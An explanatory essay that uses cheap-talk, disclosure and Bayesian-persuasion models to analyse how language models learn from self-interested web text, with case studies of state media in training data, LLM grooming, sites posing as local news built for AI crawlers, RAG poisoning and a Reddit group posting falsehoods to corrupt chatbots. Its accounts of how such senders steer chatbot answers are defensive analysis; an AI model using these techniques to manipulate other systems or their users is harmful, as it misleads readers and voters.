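# Learning the truth from web text written to persuade: cheap talk, selective disclosure and Bayesian persuasion

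## The problem: a reader who knows the evidence was chosen

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies how people who know something choose what to tell others in order to get them to act in a certain way. Economists began to model it in the early 1980s, with sales, regulation and courtrooms in mind. The same situation now arises in building large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn largely from text that their developers gather from the web. People with a stake in what readers conclude wrote much of that text, or selected it from a larger store and withheld the rest. A model that takes their pages at face value will repeat what they want repeated, but one that ignores them will lose a lot of true information, because people with a stake in a subject often know the most about it.

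### Basic terms

A *sender* is anyone who chooses what a reader will see and cares what the reader concludes, such as an estate agent advertising a house. The *receiver* is whoever must judge the truth from what senders provide, such as the buyer of the house. When the source is web text, the receiver is a language model or the developer who trains it. The *state* is the fact in question, such as whether the roof leaks, and the sender knows it better than the receiver does.

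The probability that a receiver gives to a claim before seeing the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two. It takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one old house in five has a leaking roof, so the odds of a leak are 1 to 4. The buyer notices a brown stain on the ceiling. If 80% of houses with leaking roofs have such a stain and 10% of sound houses do, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, so the probability of a leak rises from one in five to two in three.

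Agents call leaky and dry houses "charming" equally often, so the word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the buyer's odds of a leak. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral, meaning that it is equally probable in every state and so leaves every prior unchanged. A freshly painted ceiling is harder to interpret. It is a good sign if owners paint on a fixed schedule, but it is no evidence either way if they paint whenever a stain appears, and the ceiling looks the same in both cases. The likelihood ratio depends on what the owner would have done had the facts been different, which the buyer can't learn by inspecting the ceiling more closely.

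An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for senders and one for the receiver, in which each is the best reply to the other. In letters of reference, for example, teachers describe average students as excellent because they know employers discount praise, and this inflation gives employers a reason to keep discounting it. A teacher who wrote "average" would only harm the student, and an employer who took "excellent" literally would hire badly, so neither has a reason to change alone. In Milgrom's model of a salesman and a buyer, the buyer's conclusions must also fit the way the salesman actually reports, so the buyer takes into account that the reports come from a salesman.

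### Training and retrieval

Web text reaches an AI system in two ways. In *training*, the developer collects a very large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. Training can affect any later answer, even when the model has no web pages to read. In *retrieval*, the system looks up pages when a user asks a question, and the model reads them to write its answer, often citing them.

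Anthropic and OpenAI run separate web crawlers for training and for search. Anthropic's ClaudeBot collects training material, while Claude-SearchBot improves search results and Claude-User fetches pages at a user's request. A site owner can admit OpenAI's search crawler and refuse its training crawler, but if the owner admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Owners can therefore choose whether to offer their text for training, for search or for both, and their refusals shape the training corpus as much as their contributions do.

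Those refusals are not spread evenly across sources. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026, *State media control influences large language models*) point out that traditional producers of high-quality content are making it harder to access, while governments give their own content away. They compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long runs of words with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official addresses would have missed most of them.

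Waight and colleagues believe that this material has so far influenced language models indirectly and unintentionally, because the state was writing for human readers and crawlers happened to collect the text. But they also found that further training on such articles made a small model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, which gives states a reason to target training in future. Influencing a model also appeals to a sender because users see the model's answer without the source behind it, and developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts afterwards without damaging the model.

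A sender can get quicker and more visible results through retrieval. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a small site with AI-compiled dossiers on political candidates. Its founder wanted chatbots as well as people to read it. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to questions about the 2026 US election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. These figures show how much of a chatbot's evidence on one subject can come from a tiny operation that set out to supply it, though they don't show that the site misled anyone. A campaign could try the same thing to promote its candidate.

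A retrieved page comes with a URL, so the model can take into account who published it. When a model answers from training alone, it may have no record of where a claim came from. In that case the developer can do more about the problem than the model can, by choosing what goes into the training corpus.

### A favourable report, read in two ways

Suppose the claim that a certain food supplement shortens colds has a 0.3 probability of being true, judging by similar claims. A language model should assert it only if the posterior probability is at least 0.5. These numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where a judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A threshold of 0.5 is right when asserting a falsehood is as bad as staying silent about a truth. A developer who thought asserting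 a falsehood was three times as bad would set the threshold at 0.75.

The prior odds are 3 to 7. To bring them to even, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3, or about 2.3.

Now a web page appears with a favourable report on the supplement. Suppose the receiver believes that 90% of supplements that work get a favourable report and 90% of those that do not work get an unfavourable one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 27 to 7. The posterior is 27/34, or about 0.79, and the model asserts the claim.

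But suppose the manufacturer wrote the same page, word for word, and would have issued a favourable report whether or not the supplement works. It might have repeated the test until one came out well, or made the result up. The page was then certain to appear in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior stays at 0.3, and the model should not assert the claim.

A *naive reader* is a receiver that treats evidence as if nobody had chosen it. It can make this mistake without being careless about accuracy. The 90% figure may be a sound measurement from laboratories with nothing to sell, and the reader's error is to apply it to a different kind of writer. Suppose there are a hundred such claims, 30 true and 70 false, all with favourable reports. The naive reader asserts all of them and is wrong 70 times, while a reader who understands how the reports came about asserts none and misses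 30 truths.

That second reader has avoided being fooled but has learned nothing about any particular supplement. Being suspicious isn't enough to learn from a sender who would say the same thing in every case. The reader can learn only if something in the situation makes the sender behave differently when a claim is true than when it is false.

### Three families of model

Game theorists have studied three such situations, and they differ in what ties the sender's hands.

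In *cheap talk*, claims are free to make and the receiver cannot check them, as with an anonymous five-star review. The theory began with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which such claims can be informative only if the sender and the receiver want some of the same things.

In *disclosure*, the sender can show or withhold evidence but cannot forge it. For example, a company might publish only some of its genuine laboratory results. The founding papers are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper by Milgrom. Both are about what a buyer should conclude from a seller's silence.

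In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender publicly chooses a test in advance and must report the result whatever it is. For example, a manufacturer might announce the design of a trial and commit to publishing the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this model and showed that a sender can often gain from designing the test, even when the receiver is rational and knows the sender's motive.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits all three into one framework with two dimensions: whether the receiver can verify messages, and *commitment*, the sender's ability to fix a strategy in advance and keep to it. Slides for an earlier talk about the work (Frechette, 2017) list cheap talk as unverifiable messages without commitment, disclosure as verifiable messages without commitment, and Bayesian persuasion as unverifiable messages with full commitment. Bayesian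 persuasion needs no verification because a sender who is bound to a reporting rule has no opportunity to lie once the result is in.

All of these are theorems about idealised people, and few papers apply them directly to training data. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few. In its model, a user holds a private dataset and sends the learning system a costless report of it, which the system cannot check. The system takes into account that the user's interests differ from its own, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the true dataset before choosing what to learn. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, where an attacker inserts or alters training examples and the system trains on the corrupted data as it stands. The poisoned system is a naive reader in the sense used above. Judging from how training works, an ordinary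 language model looks closer to that case, since training rewards predicting a document and has no separate step for considering why somebody published it. Experiments have to establish how far models nevertheless learn to discount sources that have a stake in what readers believe.

### Judging a policy by the texts it provokes

To avoid being a naive reader, a developer can adopt a *corpus policy*, a rule for which texts enter the training set and how much each counts. For example, the rule might be "leave out pages by anyone who sells the product" or "weight each site by its past accuracy". The developer can test the rule by applying it to an existing collection of text, training a model on the result and measuring how often the model is right. But senders wrote that collection before the rule was in force, and they can change what they write once they learn which texts it favors.

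Let P be a corpus policy, T₀ the texts that existed before it, and T(P) the texts that senders produce when each has chosen a best reply to P. Let A(P, T) be the accuracy of the model that results from applying P to a body of text T. The obvious test measures A(P, T₀). A policy is *equilibrium-robust* if A(P, T(P)) is high. If senders have several best replies, the cautious score is the lowest accuracy that results from any of them. "Equilibrium-robust" is not a standard term, but game theorists make the same comparison whenever they evaluate a rule at its equilibrium.

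In the supplement example, the policy that scores better on old texts scores worse once manufacturers respond to it. Under this policy, the developer admits all test reports and treats them as 90% accurate. On the old texts, which disinterested laboratories wrote, the model makes the right decision 90% of the time. Under a rival policy, the developer excludes the reports, and the model relies on the prior, asserts nothing and is right 70% of the time. Then manufacturers discover that the model relies on test reports, and they supply a favourable one for every product. The model that admits reports now asserts everything and is right 30% of the time, while the one that excludes them is still right 70% of the time. The figures come from an invented case, but the reversal requires only that senders gain from being believed and that the developer decides how far to trust their texts from what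 other people wrote earlier.

Real senders may never reach the equilibrium that the definition assumes. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers who adjust their content to win exposure in AI search. It proves that these adjustments converge only in a relatively narrow set of cases, though it also finds convergence empirically under some other rules for selecting content. A real corpus will also mix old pages, pages written without language models in mind, and pages written mainly to influence them. A(P, T(P)) is therefore a stress test, and it is a forecast only to the extent that senders know the policy and have had time to respond to it.

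## First step: identify the senders and what they can do

A receiver that cannot tell its senders apart has to give all their reports the same weight. Suppose, in the supplement example, that each report comes from the manufacturer with probability q and from a disinterested laboratory otherwise. The manufacturer always reports success, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of

[q + 0.9(1 − q)] / [q + 0.1(1 − q)]

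If no reports come from the manufacturer, q is 0 and the ratio is 9. When q reaches one third, the ratio falls to 7/3, the lowest value at which the model should assert the claim. If q is any higher, the model has to stay silent about every supplement, including those that honest laboratories tested and found to work. A model that could identify the manufacturer's reports would ignore them and give each laboratory report a ratio of 9.

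### Five questions about a sender

The value of a sender's text depends on what the sender wants, whether it can lie, whether it can withhold information, how hard or risky faking would be, and whether it knows how the receiver judges sources.

A sender's goals determine how its text would change if the facts were different. A weather service wants its listeners to be right, so its forecasts follow the weather. A supplement manufacturer wants readers to reach the same conclusion whatever the facts are, and a few senders want the reader to be wrong. Many senders have mixed aims. A political candidate will exaggerate her record, but she wants her supporters to vote on the right day, so her website is a good source for the date of the election.

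Whether a sender can lie depends partly on the receiver. Anyone can check a claim about a senator's vote against the official record, so a sender who expects readers to check has a reason to get it right. If a chatbot repeats the claim without checking, the claim is cheap talk, like an anonymous review.

Almost everyone who publishes on the web can withhold information. The exceptions have committed themselves to disclosing it, like a manufacturer that registers a trial and binds itself to publish the result. Obstacles to faking help the receiver only if they make a false claim harder or more expensive to make than a true one. A web address costs a real newspaper and an imitation the same, so having one is no evidence of a real newsroom.

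| What the sender wants | Can it lie? | Can it withhold? | Cost of faking | Knows the rule? | Model that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of what the receiver wants, or one conclusion regardless | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Cheap talk, informative only where interests overlap |
| One conclusion | No | Yes | Prohibitive | Yes | Disclosure |
| One conclusion | No | No, but it chooses the test | Prohibitive | Yes | Bayesian persuasion |
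| One conclusion | Yes | Yes | Higher for false claims than for true ones | Yes | Costly signalling, in which a sender proves a claim by paying a price that a liar would not |
| The receiver to be wrong | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Cheap talk with opposed interests |
| Anything | Either | Either | Any | No | A fixed source, which the receiver can judge on its record |

The same sender can belong in different rows for different claims, as the candidate does with her record and the election date.

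A sender who doesn't know or care how a model chooses among sources will keep writing the same way when the developer changes the corpus policy, so the sender's past accuracy remains a fair guide. But senders can learn a good deal about the selection rule without seeing it, by asking a chatbot a question, changing a page and asking again. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes an experiment by Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots treat politicians, in which new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. At that speed a campaign could run dozens of trials in a day, whereas a campaign trying to influence a model's training would have to wait for the next model to see the result of each trial.

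### Text for people that AI also reads

State-aligned media write mostly for people, but Waight and colleagues found Chinese state articles in training data, and chatbots also find state-aligned outlets when they search the web. In October and November 2025, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and told them to cite their sources. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that state-aligned outlets appeared in 57% of the responses.

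FDD attributes this mainly to state outlets being free to read when many Western newspapers are not, a difference Waight and colleagues also noted. FDD cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages.

The 57% depends heavily on which outlets count as state-aligned. FDD's own experts decided this by hand, and they included Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited more than any other source except Wikipedia and Congress.gov. FDD is also a sender with an aim, since it wants AI companies to demote these outlets. But its explanation about access doesn't depend on that classification, because an outlet that is free to read has an advantage whether or not a government controls it.

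State outlets don't fit a single row of the table. An outlet may have a good record on routine matters, such as the date of a summit. But its claims about its own government's conduct are cheap talk, and it can also leave out true stories that would embarrass the government. A developer who gives the whole outlet one trust score will trust it too much on some subjects and too little on others.

### Who is responsible for a skewed answer?

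*LLM grooming* is the practice of publishing text in order to change what language models say. It is a natural suspicion when chatbots cite Russian state media. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) looked for it during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, using 18,263 election-related answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The study was published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga.

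In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rates also varied substantially between assistants. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned a source's links to a state.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how assistants retrieve pages. They would expect a campaign to influence voters to intensify as the vote approached, but hostile-state citations did not become more common before the election. They also compared the results with Sweden's 2026 election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. If an operation against Latvia were the cause, the Swedish figure should have been much closer to zero.

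Two further results fit the same explanation. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the hostile citations, while the Pravda network, a covert group of sites that republish Kremlin material disguised as independent news, supplied only 1%. The hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas a groomer would probably do best on topics that other outlets have neglected. The likely mechanism is that a search in Russian mostly finds pages in Russian, and the Russian state publishes a lot of those.

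The study doesn't show that the Russian state bears no responsibility. An effort that had run at a constant level for years would also produce a flat rate before an election. Latvia's rate was well above Sweden's, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues link the difference to Latvia's Russian-language media, which reflect Russia's long-standing efforts to influence Russian speakers abroad. Moscow may have helped create the text without aiming it at chatbots or at this election.

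A single skewed answer is therefore weak evidence of a campaign, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1 if assistants cite state media about as often with a campaign as without one. The distinction also affects the remedy. If the four assistants had blocked every site in the Pravda network, the 34.6% would hardly have changed. Changing how they rank Russian-language pages, or labelling state outlets, would have affected far more answers.

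Other tests also suggest that assistants inherit much of their skew from search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that state-controlled and state-aligned sites were, for the most part, about as common among AI citations as among search engine links. FDD found exceptions, such as Claude citing Pravda when asked for casualty figures in Ukraine, though the first 100 Google results for the same question contained no Pravda pages. But FDD notes that Claude uses the Brave search engine, so the difference may come from the search index rather than the model.

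The wording of a user's question can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in five languages, none of them Russian. Almost a fifth of the responses cited Russian state-attributed sources, and such citations were more likely when the question was slanted in Russia's favour.

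Campaigns have more opportunity where the mainstream press has published little, a gap researchers call a *data void*. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. On contested subjects, both models repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. This is compatible with the Latvian result, because GDI looked for gaps, while the Latvian study used questions about an election that many outlets covered. The 70% figure applies only to data voids and doesn't measure how often users' questions fall into one.

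Some state-linked senders also lie outright. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. This was a campaign, but the video may well have been meant mainly for voters, even though the AI tools spread it further.

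### Text written for AI

People who write text for AI already tailor it to their guess about how models choose sources, so they are likely to change it when the developer changes how the model chooses. This isn't dishonest in itself. The New York Times describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had little information about him, and one recommended his primary opponent, citing her focus on small businesses, which was also his focus. Lloyd used CampSight, a tool from a progressive group that recruits young candidates, to find out what information the chatbots lacked. He then published a question-and-answer page about himself, and when asked again, the chatbot favoured him.

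In terms of the five questions, Lloyd wanted votes, could leave out whatever he liked, and could see the effect of each change by asking the chatbot again. But he wrote under his own name, and opponents or the local press could expose an invented biography. The biography on his page is therefore close to disclosure, since the facts are probably true but he certainly selected them. His promises are cheap talk. The chatbot had more true information after he published than before, which is a reason not to exclude interested sources altogether. But it changed its recommendation because he had improved his website, which is weak evidence of which candidate would serve small businesses better.

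CampSight also advised Lloyd to post threads on Reddit, where readers may not recognise a candidate's interest in a message as easily as on a page that bears his name. Other senders seem to have prepared for AI readers already. The New York Times reported that the public affairs firm Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual integrity had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual sites had.

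The Ballot Brief, a site of AI-compiled candidate dossiers, is harder to classify because its aim is less clear. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, was chief marketing officer at Rumble, a video company popular with the American right. He set out to reach chatbots, and ChatGPT and Copilot often cited the site in *The Washington Post*'s tests. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the *Post*'s finding that Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests.

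Torres Ezrick's career is a reason to look for a political slant, but the errors that the *Post* found don't show one. The site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into a single profile and gave several House members the wrong committee jobs. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that mistake. Most of this looks like careless automation. Random errors make a source less informative, but they don't push its answers in one direction. A developer can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of pages against official records.

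In another test for the *Post*, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) again found careless sources. They analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. The Ballot Brief was among the top sources. Torres Ezrick told them that the site draws on official government sources and that accuracy matters to him. ChatGPT also put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district after citing myvotega.com, a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs it was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him, and he corrected the page. He apparently didn't mean to mislead anyone or know that a chatbot was reading his site. A false page therefore doesn't prove that the sender is dishonest, and a developer who assumes dishonesty will misjudge what the sender does next.

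### Senders in disguise

All five questions assume that the receiver knows who is speaking. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises an investigation in which the US broadcaster NPR could not find out who was behind the sites. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, presents itself as a news outlet for southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Those ten are part of a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. One of the promoted candidates and the party's House campaign committee denied involvement.

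Whoever built the network wanted machines to read it. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, present many articles as questions and answers, and list their articles in a plain-text file called llms.txt, which most websites lack. Faking a local press also took little effort. The operator registered 36 of the 37 sites within eight minutes.

NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search in late October 2026. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, while Gemini never cited it and declined to answer seven questions. The sites were also missing from Google's first page of results, although at least one had ranked above the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia earlier that month. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. NPR submitted each question only once, so the count of 19 is rough. But after OpenAI responded to its findings, NPR ran one query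 five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

The disguise can mislead even if every article is true. ChatGPT ranked McCann first on affordability because he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". Suppose a real local paper would report an opponent's equally detailed plan 80% of the time if one existed. The paper's silence would then be fair evidence against such a plan, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. A site that exists to promote McCann would be silent whether or not the plan existed, so its ratio is 1. A reader who mistakes the site for a newspaper would therefore wrongly treat its silence as evidence that no opponent has such a plan.

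NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the same problem on a wider scale. Its audit found that leading chatbots cite partisan sites posing as local news nearly half the time when asked about candidates and issues those sites had covered, according to SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). The rate across all election questions would presumably be lower.

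State-linked senders also benefit from disguise. The British think tank Demos uses the term *RAG poisoning* for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots with web search will rely on it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved pages. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives an example from the Demos study: a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining, and cited a foundation created by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.

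### Groups that want the model to be wrong

The senders so far want readers to believe something in particular, but some senders post falsehoods to damage AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that does this, which was founded in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after being bitten by the vice president, who they said was 205 years old. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary included the claim that Trump was dead. The summary appeared with search results soon after the posts, so it probably drew on retrieved pages rather than training data.

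Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that this is functionally similar to what brands do when they optimise their pages for AI. The methods are much alike, but the aims differ. A brand wants customers to find the shop, so its page is a good source for the opening hours, whereas there is no subject on which the poisoners want the model to be right.

When interests are completely opposed, cheap talk cannot help the receiver in equilibrium. If the group posted only falsehoods on yes-or-no questions, a developer who recognised its posts could learn the truth by reversing them. A group that understood this would mix in enough true statements that neither believing its posts nor reversing them would help. The developer's best reply is to ignore the posts, which requires recognising them.

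The rabies story should have been easy to recognise as a joke, since any human reader would find it absurd. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire and would not generally count as misleading under its policy. That may be a reasonable rule for a site that people read, but it leaves AI developers to filter out the jokes themselves.

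## Claims that cost nothing to make

A tourist board wants visitors to think its beach is a little better than it is, but not far better, because disappointed visitors leave angry reviews. It can write whatever it likes, and nobody can check before travelling. Crawford and Sobel built their model of cheap talk for this mixture of shared and opposed interests.

### How a biased sender and a rational reader settle on vague words

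Let the quality of the beach be a number s between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The board knows s and publishes a message, and the visitor reads it and forms an estimate a. The visitor's loss is (a − s)², so she wants a to equal s. The board's loss is (a − s − b)², so it wants her estimate to be too high by b. The visitor knows b, which is the board's bias.

Suppose b is 0.1 and visitors believe any exact score the board publishes. A board whose beach deserves 0.5 will publish 0.6 and get the estimate it wants. If visitors learn to subtract 0.1, the board will publish 0.7. No rule for converting published scores into true ones can last, because the board will always choose whichever score makes visitors estimate 0.6.

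Vaguer claims can still be credible. Suppose the board uses only two descriptions, "pleasant" and "superb", which lead visitors to the estimate a₁ and the higher estimate a₂. The board prefers whichever estimate is closer to s + b. It therefore writes "superb" if s + b is above the midpoint of a₁ and a₂ and "pleasant" if it is below, so a single cutoff in quality separates the two descriptions. The same comparison applies to any pair of messages, so in every equilibrium the messages divide the scale into intervals, and a message reveals only which interval the beach falls in.

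A board whose beach lies exactly at the cutoff t must be indifferent between the two descriptions:

t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2

The visitor's best estimate is the average of the qualities that remain possible, which here is the midpoint of the interval. If the interval below t has length L and the one above has length L′, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + L′/2. Putting these into the equation gives L′ = L + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L₁, then N intervals have a total length of N·L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L₁ has to be positive, N intervals fit only if

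2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the board can use at most two. The upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one, which puts the cutoff at 0.3. Visitors estimate 0.15 when they read "pleasant" and 0.65 when they read "superb". A board with a beach at the cutoff wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A board with a beach of quality 0.31 calls it superb, but this doesn't fool visitors, who know that the word covers everything from 0.3 up.

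A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. With b = 0.01 there can be seven intervals, and their widths increase from 0.023 for the lowest to 0.263 for the highest, so a sender who exaggerates upwards is most informative when the news is bad.

Two intervals require 4b < 1, so a board with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey nothing. Suppose b = 0.3 and visitors expect a cutoff of 0.5. They estimate 0.25 for "pleasant" and 0.75 for "superb", so every board with a beach above 0.2 prefers "superb". Visitors who notice this lower their estimates to 0.1 and 0.6, but then every board with a beach above 0.05 prefers "superb". After one more round, every board prefers "superb", so the word conveys nothing about the beach.

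The bound of 1/4 applies to a single one-way message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) proves that a longer exchange between sender and receiver can improve the outcome for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, or about 0.35. A web page in a training corpus doesn't allow such an exchange, so 1/4 is the more relevant bound for web text.

A sender can also report the exact truth if the possible facts are far enough apart. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A board with a bias of 0.1 would then tell the truth, because claiming the next value up would lead to a result 0.15 above its ideal, while the truth leads to one only 0.1 below it. The intervals appear when the sender can exaggerate slightly.

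These results are theorems. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

If visitors ignore the board, it has no reason to base its words on the quality of the beach. And if its words don't depend on the quality, visitors are right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. It exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the sender has no bias.

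The visitor and the board both do worse if she ignores what it says. With b = 0.1, her average squared error is about 0.083 if she ignores the board and 0.031 if the two descriptions carry their equilibrium meanings. The board's average loss is always hers plus b², so it gains just as much when she understands it. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and they suggest that people will tend to settle on it.

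Wolitzky describes a later argument for the same conclusion, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. A board with the worst possible beach ought to be able to confess, since no sender with an upward bias would pretend to be that bad. This board wants an estimate of 0.1. In the babbling equilibrium visitors estimate 0.5, so the board would rather confess and get an estimate of 0. In the two-interval equilibrium they estimate 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so the board would rather not confess. When all states are equally likely, only the equilibrium with the most intervals gives this board no reason to confess.

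Babbling gives developers a reason to be careful about ignoring a whole class of interested sources. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has measured the effect on a training corpus. If no model gives any weight to tourist boards, a board writing for models gains nothing by distinguishing good beaches from bad ones. Its pages become uninformative, and a later check of their quality will seem to justify the exclusion. The effect should be weaker for pages the board still writes mainly for people.

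### What a claim means

In the model, the receiver should interpret any cheap-talk claim as the set of states in which this sender would have made it. When the tourist board calls a beach "superb", that means its quality is somewhere above 0.3. A guidebook with no stake might use the word only for the best tenth of beaches, whose average quality is 0.95. A reader who assumed the board used the word the same way would overestimate the beach's quality by 0.3 on average.

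The rule fits the odds calculation used earlier. The claim that the beach is better than 0.5 starts at even odds. If it is true, the board always writes "superb". If it is false, the board writes "superb" only for beaches between 0.3 and 0.5, which is 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The same rule makes the supplement manufacturer's bare assertion worthless as evidence. The manufacturer would send whichever message most raised readers' belief in the product, whether or not the product works, so readers would learn nothing from it. More emphatic wording doesn't help, because a manufacturer with a useless product can write the same words. A lecturer at MIT gives the everyday example of an employer who asks applicants how good they are, and all of them say they are good.

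A sender with such a fixed goal can still be informative about questions that don't affect the goal. Wolitzky's notes include an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer compares it with an alternative that has the same distribution. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a value of 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that product to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming the wrong product would give the same chance of a sale.

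This suggests that a manufacturer's comparison of its own products deserves more weight than its praise of them. But a seller that earns a higher profit margin on one product will tend to recommend that one, and Wolitzky notes that it is unclear whether such equilibria survive even small preferences of this kind.

### When the message is a training set

Aryal and colleagues apply the Crawford–Sobel model to machine learning by treating a whole dataset as the cheap-talk message. The state is the model that a learner would fit to the sender's true data, and the reply is the model that the learner actually adopts. In their running example, a user supplies data for scoring loan applications and wants the scores to be more generous than the true data would justify.

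Suppose first that a single number w between 0 and 1 describes how generous the fitted model is. The learner wants to adopt w, and the user wants w + b. For any continuous prior that covers the whole range, Aryal and colleagues prove that the dataset can influence the learner in some equilibrium if and only if there is a cutoff t with

t + b = (average w below t + average w above t)/2

This is the tourist board's indifference condition without the assumption that all values are equally likely. If they are equally likely, the condition again reduces to b < 1/4. With b = 0.1, the user's best dataset reveals only whether w is below or above 0.3. The user can choose any dataset for which the model that fits it falls in the right interval, because the learner uses only the interval.

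The figure of 1/4 depends on the prior. As t approaches 0, the right side of the equation approaches half the overall average of w, so any bias below half that average leaves something to learn. This means a learner who doesn't know how generous such models usually are can't tell how much bias would make a dataset worthless.

The results are more encouraging for models with many parameters, as real models have. Suppose the loan model has one weight for income and another for credit score, and the user wants both to be higher by the same amount. The user has no stake in which weight is larger, so a dataset can reveal which one is, provided that the learner's two possible replies are equally generous overall. Aryal and colleagues prove that this is possible for any bias, however large, if the prior is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same in every direction from its average.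 The proof divides the possible models in two with a cut through the average, chosen so that the two replies differ only in a direction at right angles to the bias. Lying about which side the truth is on would then bring the user no closer to the biased goal, so the user has no reason to do it.

A second theorem reaches a stronger result by assuming instead that what the user wants to exaggerate is statistically independent of everything else in the model. There is then an equilibrium in which the user reveals everything else exactly and is vague only in the direction of the bias. A model with a thousand parameters might therefore lose precision in only one direction.

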